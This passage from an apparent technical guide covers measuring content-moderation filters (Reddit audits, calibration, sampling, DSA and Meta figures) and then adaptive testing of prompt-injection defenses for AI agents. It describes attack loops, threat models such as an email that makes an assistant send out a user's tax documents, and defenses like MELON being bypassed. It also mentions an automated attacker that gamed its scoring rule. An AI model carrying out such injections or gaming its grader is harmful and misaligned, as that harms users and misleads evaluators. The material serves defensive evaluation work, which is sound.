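$$D(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \in A(x_i)]$$

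The term in the sum is 1 if the decision is in the set and 0 if it isn't. If each post has only one acceptable answer, $D$ is ordinary accuracy. If every set contained both "allow" and "remove", every filter would score 100%. The evaluator should therefore report how many posts have two acceptable answers and fix the sets before looking at the filter's decisions.

### Reddit's audit of 193,000 decisions

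In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (April 2026), O'Herlihy and Català used a model to decide which answers were acceptable. Their study covers more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made about past Reddit content and that Reddit never enforced.

A model acting as auditor received the content, Reddit's rules, the community's own rules and past decisions, and the decision under review. It had to cite a rule and state whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then rated the decision at one of three levels. A decision is "robustly defensible" if an explicit rule clearly authorizes it, and "plausibly defensible" if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. It is "indefensible" if no rule authorizes it, if the content complies with the cited rule, or if the decision's reasoning depends on ideas that aren't in the rules.

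The researchers count both of the first two levels as defensible. They report results for a random sample and for a "balanced" sample with more contested cases:

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensible | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules could support the opposite | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Moderators agreed, but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

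In the balanced sample, the model and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor classified 1,311 of the model's decisions (19%) as indefensible, and the researchers count these as model errors. The other 5,449 were defensible, because the rules allowed either answer or because the model followed the written rules while the moderators applied an unwritten one. The researchers report these two kinds of case together, but the difference is important. If everyone in a community knows the unwritten rule, its members will regard the filter's decision as wrong, and the moderators should write the rule down.

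In the balanced sample, the 5.8% comes to about 1,150 decisions that the moderators agreed with but the auditor rejected. They make up nearly half of all the decisions the auditor rejected. A test that only compared the filter with the moderators would have counted these 1,150 as correct.

The gap between 45.7% and 92.3% makes the change look larger than it is, because F1 isn't a share of decisions. It ignores content that both the model and the moderators approved, which is most content in ordinary traffic. In the balanced sample, the model and the moderators made the same decision 66% of the time, and 87.3% of decisions were defensible. That is a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 33 when F1 is used instead of the agreement rate.

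O'Herlihy and Català also tested whether more specific rules reduce ambiguity. They audited 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, using three versions of the same rules:

| Version of the rules | Defensible | Rules could support the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

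The short descriptions accounted for most of the effect, which was concentrated in removals, where the ambiguous share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. Unlike an approval, which requires only that no rule was broken, a removal needs a rule that authorizes it. More detailed rules made the right answer clearer but hardly changed how many decisions passed the audit.

### Objections to the audit

O'Herlihy and Català work for Reddit, which benefits from a method that makes its moderation look better. They also defend flexible rules as a deliberate choice, partly because very specific rules can create loopholes. Their results may still be right, but outsiders should repeat the audit on other companies' data.

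A more serious problem is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is itself a model and might tend to accept whatever decision it receives. In one calibration test on the balanced sample, the same model both made the decisions and audited them. The researchers acknowledge that this can inflate the auditor's confidence and leave a comparison between different models to future work.

They offer several replies to the charge of circularity. One is that the auditor found about 80% of the disputed decisions defensible, which they take as evidence against a bias toward the first model. This argument is backwards, because a biased auditor would also find most of that model's decisions defensible. Their reply from the AskReddit test is better. An auditor that ignored the rules should have given the same results for all three versions, and this one did not. But that mainly supports the measure of ambiguity,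 since the defensible share barely changed. They also point out that the auditor's internal probabilities varied more on cases it had called ambiguous, but that evidence comes from the same model.

In the best check of the auditor, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This is encouraging, although 30 cases are too few to show which kinds of content the auditor misjudges. The auditor evidently doesn't accept every decision. In a separate test, the researchers reversed 123 decisions, and their system, which combined the audit with a check on the cited rule, caught 115 of them.

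The auditor is less dependable on hard cases. The researchers audited 100 contested cases 1,000 times each. In 44 of them, the auditor called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but less than 90% of runs. The researchers blame unclear rules, because the cases they had expected to be unstable remained more unstable even when they changed the model's randomness setting. Whatever the cause, a single verdict on such a case is unreliable.

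Lu and colleagues give another reason for caution. The best model they tested had an F1 score of 69.3% at identifying which rules applied to a post, compared with 91.2% for human experts. At recognizing when the evidence was insufficient, the best model scored 64.5% and the experts 88.9%. Auditing a decision is a different task from making one, and newer models may do better, but people should still review a sample of any model's audits.

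Vague rules are also a problem because a rule such as "be respectful" could justify removing almost any angry post. On AskReddit, 97.4% of decisions were defensible even when the auditor saw only the rules' titles. The researchers therefore report ambiguity alongside defensibility, and suggest automatic enforcement only in communities where at least 90% of decisions are defensible and no more than 15% are ambiguous. Of 270 communities, 65 had mostly defensible decisions but too much ambiguity.

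That is a sensible safeguard, but the measure of ambiguity includes some cases that aren't ambiguous. It counts nearly nine in ten of the indefensible decisions because the auditor reported that the rules could support the opposite decision. If the rules support only that opposite decision, the case isn't ambiguous. Such cases may account for about a third of the ambiguity reported in the random sample.

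Decisions that are each defensible can still be unfair together. Suppose the forum's filter removes the post that calls Hale a parasite but leaves up one that calls another landlord a leech. If the rules could support either answer, both decisions pass. The auditor considers past decisions, which may discourage this, but the final score treats each decision separately, so it wouldn't change if every close call went against one political group. O'Herlihy and Català value the room that flexible rules leave for human judgment, but they don't test whether the filter applies those rules consistently. An evaluator can test this with pairs of posts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the target's name or party.

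The audit is therefore more useful for sorting disagreements than for producing a final grade. Moderators don't have time to discuss all 6,760, but they could first review the decisions the auditor called indefensible and then use the ambiguous ones to find rules that need rewriting.

### A score belongs to one policy and one date

When a policy clause changes, some of the labels must change too. *PolicyShiftGuard*, the July 2026 benchmark that keeps an image fixed and varies the policy, contains 2,000 questions about 265 images. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is "allow" under some rules and "block" under others. For example, a policy for medical education may allow nudity in a medical context, while a family-safe policy blocks it everywhere.

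To make the labels, the researchers had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and took the majority answer for each fact. A program then applied the rules to those facts. If a clause changes, nobody has to look at the images again, as long as the recorded facts cover the new clause. People who answered the same questions matched the labels about 89% of the time, so the labels are open to dispute.

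The benchmark also measures how often a filter gets both answers right when a policy change reverses the correct decision on the same image. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a filter built for safety work, had an average F1 score of 59.2% but got both answers right only 3.2% of the time. Blocking is the correct answer to about half of the questions, so a filter that blocked every image would have an F1 score of about 67% and would never get both answers right. A respectable F1 score therefore doesn't show that a filter will follow the policy when it changes.

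At Pinterest, every label is tied to a specific version of the policy. When the policy changes, specialists relabel the golden set under the new rules and compare the two sets of labels. Tian and colleagues can then see which kinds of posts are labeled differently before they change any filter, and they retest every model and group of reviewers against the new labels. *Case as Judge* describes a method that takes much less work, in which moderators search for past cases that the change might affect and review only those. However, any case the search misses keeps its old label.

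Scores also go out of date even when the policy stays the same, because people start posting different things. Pinterest therefore tests its model on the newest labeled content. It also repeats an old test with the same model and posts, so its engineers know to look for a software fault if the result changes.

The town forum might report that its filter was 92% accurate on a random sample of February's posts, judged by the March 3 policy, and that 4% of the sampled posts had two acceptable answers. If the owners decide in April that landlords count as businesses, they will have to relabel the posts about landlords and recalculate the score.

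## Policy filters: measuring errors and setting the threshold

Even with labels they trust, the town forum's owners have to decide how suspicious a post must look before the filter removes it. They can set this threshold with a short calculation based on how much harm they think each kind of mistake does.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a post has probability $q$ of breaking the policy. If the filter allows it, the expected cost is $q \, c_{\text{miss}}$. If the filter blocks it, the expected cost is $(1-q) \, c_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is cheaper when $(1-q) \, c_{\text{block}} < q \, c_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

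$$q > \frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is four times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. If the reverse is true, the threshold is 0.8.

Both can be right, even on the same forum. A missed threat to burn down Peter Hale's house could end in a fire, while a post wrongly removed as a threat takes its author a few minutes to rewrite. For insults, the owners may care more about letting tenants complain. They should then remove a possible threat that has a 50% chance of breaking the rules but leave up a possible insult with the same chance. To set each threshold, the owners only need to decide how many wrongful removals they would accept to prevent one miss, because the threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If they would accept four, the threshold is 0.2.

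Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score instead. If the filter's scores are true probabilities, that threshold is always half the best F1 score, so it can't be above 0.5, even for a forum that needs a threshold of 0.8.

### When a score of 0.2 doesn't mean 20%

The rule works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the posts scored 0.2 break the policy, about 80% of those scored 0.8 do, and so on. To check this, an evaluator groups a random sample of posts by score, has people label them and compares the share of violations in each group with the score. Suppose only 5% of the posts scored 0.2 are violations, and missing a violation is four times as bad as removing an acceptable post. Removing a hundred of these posts would mean 95 wrongful removals, while leaving them up would mean 5 missed violations, which are as bad as 20 wrongful removals,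 so the filter should leave them up. The owners can fix this without retraining the filter by finding the score at which 20% of posts are violations and blocking posts that score above it.

Scores often come out too high because developers train filters on far more violations than real traffic contains. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe a Polish-language filter whose dataset was about 45% harmful. Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, judged only 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe. If a filter is calibrated where a share $\pi$ of posts are violations, and the share elsewhere is $\pi'$, the corrected probability $q'$ satisfies

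$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.5 on the first mix corresponds to a probability of about 3% on the second. The correction assumes that only the mix has changed and that violations look alike in both places. This is rarely exactly true, so it is better to check the result against fresh labels.

Another reason to check Bielik Guard's scores is that its developers trained it to predict what share of annotators would put a text in a category such as hate or crime. A score of 0.5 is therefore a prediction that annotators will split evenly, not a 50% chance that the text breaks a particular forum's rules.

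The filter's first version flagged too many texts as crime because of a badly calibrated threshold. Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold without changing how they trained the model. For the smaller of their two models, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real user prompts | 1.20% | 0.63% |
| Precision, real user prompts | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| Recall, 520 toxic prompts, mostly about crime | 70.2% | 55.7% |

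Whether this was an improvement depends on how many prompts are toxic. The new version wrongly flags about 6 fewer of every 1,000 harmless prompts but misses 145 more of every 1,000 toxic ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the new version is better when fewer than about 4% of prompts are toxic. If a miss is four times as bad, it is better only below 1%. These percentages are rough because the two error rates come from different test sets.

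### Sampling both piles

To measure a filter in use, an evaluator needs one random sample of what it removed and another of what it allowed. Suppose a filter has removed 20,000 of a million posts (the counts are invented):

| | Posts | Sampled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20,000 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 18,000 |
| Allowed | 980,000 | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 4,900 |

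Precision is 90%. Recall is 18,000 out of 22,900, or 79%, and the prevalence of violations before filtering is about 2.3%.

The precision estimate is more reliable than the estimate of misses. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 87% to 92%. The estimate of misses depends on just ten posts, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 2,400 to 9,000. Recall could therefore be as low as 67% or as high as 88%, even if the 18,000 is exact. An evaluator who reports "79% recall" without that range claims far more than the sample supports. The range also doesn't account for labeling mistakes and disputed labels, which a larger sample won't fix.

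Labeling more allowed posts would narrow the range, but 199 out of 200 of them are acceptable. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) recommends using a classifier's scores to sample likely violations more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. If post $i$ had probability $p_i$ of entering the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of violations is

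$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

A violation that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 violations, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000. Posts with low scores still need a reasonable chance of selection, because they include the violations that the filter wrongly scored as very unlikely to be violations. If the evaluator samples very few low-scoring posts, finding one violation among them can greatly change the estimate.

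Prevalence can also mean a share of views rather than posts. Facebook (2019) defined it as how often people see violating content, relative to all the content they see. This definition suits a platform where some posts have a few readers and others have millions. But it measures what remains after filtering, so it can't be used in the expected-cost formula as $\pi$, the share of violations among incoming posts.

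User reports are cheaper than labeling but a poor substitute for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a system for estimating prevalence daily, found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports.

### Why appeals mislead

Appeals seem to offer ready-made labels, because someone has already reviewed the decision. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies, which hear users' complaints about platform decisions, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved.

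Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 300 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 700 whose posts did break the rules, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 30% of the appeals, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. If the platform made appealing easier and more rule-breakers appealed, the reversal rate would fall without any change to the filter.

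Missed violations are even harder to find this way, because the author of a post that wrongly stays up has no reason to complain. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, accepts cases about content that a platform has left up, but someone else has to object strongly enough to file a case.

Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of mistakes that a random sample is too small to contain. If twenty tenants appeal because the filter removed the word "parasite" from posts about head lice, the owners learn that the filter makes this mistake, but not how common it is.

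### Which posts to send to a person

A filter can also send a post to a human reviewer. If a review costs $c_r$ and the reviewer always decides correctly, review is worthwhile when $c_r$ is less than both $q \, c_{\text{miss}}$ and $(1-q) \, c_{\text{block}}$. If a wrongful removal costs 1, a miss costs 4 and a review costs 0.2, the filter should allow posts with $q$ below 0.05, remove those with $q$ above 0.8 and send the rest to a reviewer. If a review cost more than 0.8 instead, no post would be worth reviewing.

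Reviewers aren't always correct, though, and people disagree about many of the posts in the middle. On a disputed post, one reviewer's answer may just replace the filter's result with one person's opinion. If a forum knew which posts people were likely to disagree about, it could send those to a senior moderator or a small panel.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to predict this. They gave five copies of one language model different instructions, such as to focus on preventing harm or on protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. The researchers then measured how similar the explanations were and whether at least four of the five copies agreed. They suspected that posts would be most contested when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions.

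They tested this on 1,000 English items from a hate-speech dataset that preserves each annotator's rating. The copies failed to reach four-to-one agreement on 762 items, so sending every such split to a person would have saved little work. The copies gave similar explanations on 127 of the 762, and human disagreement was highest on these, averaging 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 on the other 635.

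The combined method scored an F1 of 0.59 at identifying the quarter of items that people disagreed about most. A method based only on how much the explanations differed scored 0.51, and flagging every item would have scored about 0.40. Results were similar with two other language models. When all five copies had the same instructions, the advantage disappeared.

This gain is modest but real. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the copies agree for similar reasons. But contrary to the theory, people disagreed more about those items (0.59) than about items where the copies agreed for different reasons (0.34). The copies agreed for similar reasons on only 41 items, so this may be chance, but a forum shouldn't automate such decisions on this evidence.

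The study also measured only whether people disagree, not whether sending a post to a person leads to a better decision. Wawer and Chudziak didn't test the method with professional moderators, and they call for such a study before anyone makes claims about its use in practice. A forum could run a small version of that study by sending half of the flagged posts to a panel and half to a single moderator, then asking specialists to judge the results.

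### Errors that fall on one group

A filter can have a low overall false positive rate and still have a high one for a particular group of users. Suppose 95% of a forum's acceptable posts are in standard English and 5% are in a local dialect, and the filter wrongly removes 1% of the first group and 12% of the second. The overall false positive rate is only 1.55%, but an acceptable post in the dialect is twelve times as likely to be removed as one in standard English, and lowering the overall rate might not help dialect speakers.

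Wróbel and colleagues found that multilingual filters such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 raised more false alarms on Polish text than their own filter, Bielik Guard. Llama Guard 3 has a reported F1 score of 0.94 on English chatbot replies, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not have expected the problem. Even a filter made for Polish can do badly. HerBERT-PL-Guard, which is the same size as the smaller Bielik Guard model, had a precision of 32% on real Polish prompts, compared with Bielik Guard's 78%. Its developers had trained it partly on translated examples, which may not resemble how Poles write.

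Wróbel and colleagues were testing their own product against its rivals, and the English and Polish results come from different tests, so the results don't establish how much accuracy a multilingual filter loses in Polish. They are still a good reason to test a filter separately in each language before using it in that language.

An evaluator calculates the cost $C_g(f)$ for each group $g$ and reports the largest as well as the average. Small samples can make the largest figure misleading. If a filter has a true error rate of 5% in each of 24 languages, and an evaluator labels 100 posts per language, there is about an even chance that the measured error rate will be 10% or more in at least one language. The evaluator should therefore draw a new sample for the language that looks worst before concluding that the filter works poorly in that language.

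The worst-served group differs from the worst case in the security formula, though both involve a maximum. $\max_g C_g(f)$ is the largest of a few averages, each over ordinary posts by people who aren't trying to beat the filter. The security formula uses the single most damaging input an attacker could send, which may be unlike anything a group normally writes. A filter could treat every dialect equally and still let a carefully written attack through, so testing by dialect doesn't replace testing with attackers.

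### What the Digital Services Act reveals

In the EU, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 also requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The first reports to use the Commission's common template cover the second half of 2025.

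Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results from eight platforms. The last column below is a calculation from the other three. If accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ all describe the same set of posts, the share of violations in that set must be

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
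|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95–98% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Facebook reports perfect accuracy, after rounding, for a system that misses nearly half of all violations, which is possible because violations are so rare.

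The recall column does not show that TikTok's filter is much better than Facebook's. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, while TikTok's fit a set in which nearly everything broke the rules, perhaps because the company mostly checked posts that its systems or users had already flagged. If so, the calculation would leave out violations that nobody had noticed, and recall would look much higher than it is.

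Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same posts. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, at most about 12% of decisions could be wrong, but an accuracy of 84% means 16% were. The company may have averaged the figures in different ways. YouTube probably used an unusual definition for its very low recall figure, since its recall for advertisements was above 99.9%.

TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but the figure for the second half, reported on the new template, was 91.8%. A change in what the company measured seems more likely than a sudden, steep decline in its moderation. For the first half of 2026, Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. If the precision of those automated removals was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of them were mistakes.

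The breakdown by language is even less complete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which doesn't separate the languages in a multilingual country like Belgium. The new template has put the figures in one format, but for most of these platforms a regulator still can't tell whether moderation works worse in Maltese than in German.

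### Meta's one mistake in ten

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also publishes worldwide figures. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech and rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and notes that the estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

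Later in 2025, Meta began publishing its precision regularly. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content, sometimes in pairs with a third person breaking ties, and that the company calculates a 95% range. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so Instagram seems to have improved. The January 2025 estimate is harder to compare because it may not have covered the same kinds of removal.

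Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) measures the quarter's errors in two ways. About one in ten removals was a mistake, and Meta mistakenly removed fewer than one in every thousand pieces of content that users produced. By the second measure, a typical user is unlikely to have a post wrongly removed. The first is more relevant to someone whose post has just disappeared, since it means there is a fair chance Meta got it wrong. It is also the better guide to whether Meta's systems remove too much, because almost any filter that removed very little would have a low error rate by the second measure.

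A global average can also hide large differences between policies. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million that involve violence or incitement. Suppose precision were 92% on 300 million spam removals and only 60% on 8 million removals for violence. The overall figure would still be 91%. Meta already measures these areas separately when estimating its total mistakes, so it could publish the separate figures too. Those figures still wouldn't show whether the mistakes fall on particular groups. The digital-rights organization EFF (2025) pointed to press reports that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, which readers can't confirm or rule out from a platform-wide average.

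Averages over time have the same weakness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025, although the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

Precision doesn't measure misses. For those, Meta publishes prevalence. The two numbers are best read together when a company decides to remove less. Prevalence stayed steady in most areas in the first half of 2026, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% of views to 0.20%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Changes in labeling can also move the figure. Instagram's measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose by about half in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

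### Harmful replies and needless refusals

A chatbot often enforces its developer's policy itself, by refusing, with no separate filter or numerical threshold. Evaluators can still measure both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does so with two sets of prompts that cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. One set contains harmful requests, and the other contains acceptable requests about sensitive subjects. (The card also tests prompt injection, which needs an attacker who adapts.)

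| Model and setting | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Refusals of acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, without a system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Opus 4.8, without a system prompt | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Fable 5, without a system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% |

Comparing the models requires both columns. Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on both measures, but the choice between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 depends on how much harm each type of error does.

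The system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on claude.ai, had much the same effect as a lower threshold. It prevented 22 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about 4 extra refusals per 1,000 acceptable ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, using the prompt is worthwhile when more than about 15% of sensitive requests are harmful. If a harmful reply is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, 2% is enough. Neither percentage applies to all traffic, because most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which neither set of prompts covers.

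Opus 5 scored lower in longer conversations. Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of simulated users, another Claude model played them, and a grader used a written rubric to judge whether Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of conversations about elections, 86% about child safety and 69% about suicide and self-harm. By comparison, 99.28% of its replies to single, potentially risky requests about suicide and self-harm were harmless.

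The drop is partly due to length, since a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The simulated users also pushed the model gradually toward harmful content. And the tests don't measure quite the same thing, because a reply can be inappropriate without helping anyone do harm. In the conversations about suicide, for example, the weaknesses Anthropic describes include overlong answers and speculation about diagnoses.

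Each topic has its own rubric, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between topics. Opus 5's 69% on suicide doesn't mean it handles that topic worse than elections, since the suicide rubric may be stricter. Comparing two models on the same topic is fairer, but Opus 5's 69% has a margin of 9 percentage points either way and Opus 4.8's 61% has a margin of 10, so the newer model may be no better. Opus 5 scored 90% on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes instructions to keep such answers short and not to name methods of self-harm.

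## Security defenses: testing against an attacker who adapts

Existing attacks are a poor test of an email assistant, because attackers will design new ones with its defenses in mind. The evaluator therefore has to decide what kind of attacker to simulate, then attack the assistant as that attacker would.

### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For the email assistant, the attacker might want the user's tax documents sent to an outside address. They know which assistant the user has and how its defenses work. They can email the user and practice on their own account, but they can't read the user's inbox or see the score the filter gives each message. They can send 300 emails, work for forty hours and spend 500 dollars on computing.

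Researchers make very different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has only read about the general families of defense, and doesn't know which one the agent has, if any, or what the user will ask it to do. This attacker also learns only about successful attacks. For example, someone who diverts payments can count the payments that arrive but never finds out how many attempts failed.

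Attackers' access to the model varies just as much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker with full access can use the model's internal numbers to calculate which change to a text would help the attack most. One with partial access sees the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, and one with the least access sees only the finished output. Two studies can both report an "adaptive attack" while assuming different levels of access, so a success rate means little unless the threat model is reported with it.

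### Checking what happened

The test also needs a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded, and the best rules are based on the outcome. AgentDojo, a public test bed that many of these studies use, gives an agent simulated email, messaging and travel accounts. After each run, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If the goal was to have the agent send a file, an agent that sends it fails the test, even if it then says it refused.

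Rules that inspect only text make more mistakes. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, scored agents' written answers with fixed rules and report that such rules can miss a secret leaked inside a refusal, and can count an attack as successful when the agent approves code it has already repaired. A language model can judge the answers instead. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, inspected 100 of their judge's verdicts and found 98 correct. But an attack can also fool the model acting as judge. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because one of the automated attackers they trained had learned to earn high scores by exploiting the scoring rule without defeating the defense.

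The check should also record whether the agent finished the user's task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard, an injection filter from Meta, with an agent built on Google's Gemma. The filter cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks the agent finished under attack also fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

### Why the attacker gets to know the design

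Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key overnight, but replacing the whole system may take years.

The same reasoning applies to a filter in front of an email assistant. Former employees know its design, vendors describe it in their documentation, and anyone can download several popular filters. An attacker without this information can still learn a lot by trial and error. If a defense works only while its design is secret, its owner cannot tell when it has stopped working.

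Secrecy gave only limited protection to MELON, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as caused by outside text rather than by the user. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search that had no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that had MELON's paper and code succeeded 95% of the time.

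Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that passwords and keys stay secret. It doesn't imply that the attacker can read the user's inbox or see the filter's scores, so the threat model has to specify separately whether the attacker has that access.

### What happened with image classifiers

The demand for adaptive tests comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier misidentify a picture by making tiny changes to it, and in the 2010s researchers proposed many defenses. Many of these did well against fixed attacks, Ma and colleagues recount, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that they broke once attackers took the defense into account. Some had only hidden the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to choose the next change, so the standard attack could no longer find the misleading pictures even though they still existed.

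In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published advice on testing security defenses, including a warning that a score against one fixed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The advice proved hard to apply. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Designers may not be the best people to attack their own work, even when they try in good faith.

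Researchers working on language models then largely went back to static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. Geng and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for prompt injection, all of them static. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defenses are tested less well than image defenses were a decade earlier.

Text is harder to attack automatically than images are. With images, a calculation that takes little compute beats most defenses more reliably than any person could. With text, a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so an automated attack can't rely on small, steady improvements. One well-known gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to write a phrase of about twenty short word fragments. People working by trial and error often do better, which makes a thorough test slower and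 harder to automate.

### Propose, score, select, revise

Most adaptive tests repeat the same four steps. For the email assistant, an attack-writing model proposes a batch of emails. The tester puts each one in a test inbox, asks the assistant to summarize the unread messages, and scores what the assistant did. The attack-writing model then receives the most promising emails, along with a record of what happened, and revises them. The cycle continues until an attack works or the budget runs out.

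Scoring is the difficult step. If attempts are scored only as "worked" or "failed", an attacker whose attempts have all failed can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore has a second model read the agent's response and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. Other versions of the loop use the scores to retrain the model that writes the attacks, or replace that model with a person.

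A test of this kind can establish that a defense is weak but can't establish that it is strong. The worst-case standard asks for the most damaging attack in $A(B)$, the set of everything an attacker could do within budget $B$. A tester tries only some smaller set $T$ of those attacks, so

$$\max_{a \in T} \; s_f(a)\,L(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A(B)} \; s_f(a)\,L(a)$$

A security test measures how often the attacks tried against a defense succeed, while the system's owner needs to know how often the best possible attack would succeed. A better attacker can only raise the measured rate. If an evaluator has run several attacks, including old static ones, the right figure to report is the highest success rate among them.

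### The Attacker Moves Second

The most influential test of this kind was published in October 2025. Fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defenses, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. Against most of the defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported bypassing eight defenses more than half the time in April 2025, but the October study was larger and used human attackers as well as automated attacks.

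Seven of the twelve defenses protect an agent from outside, and the study tested these on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with several models. The static column below uses the attack that comes with AgentDojo, and the search column gives the share of scenarios in which the automated search found a working attack within 800 queries:

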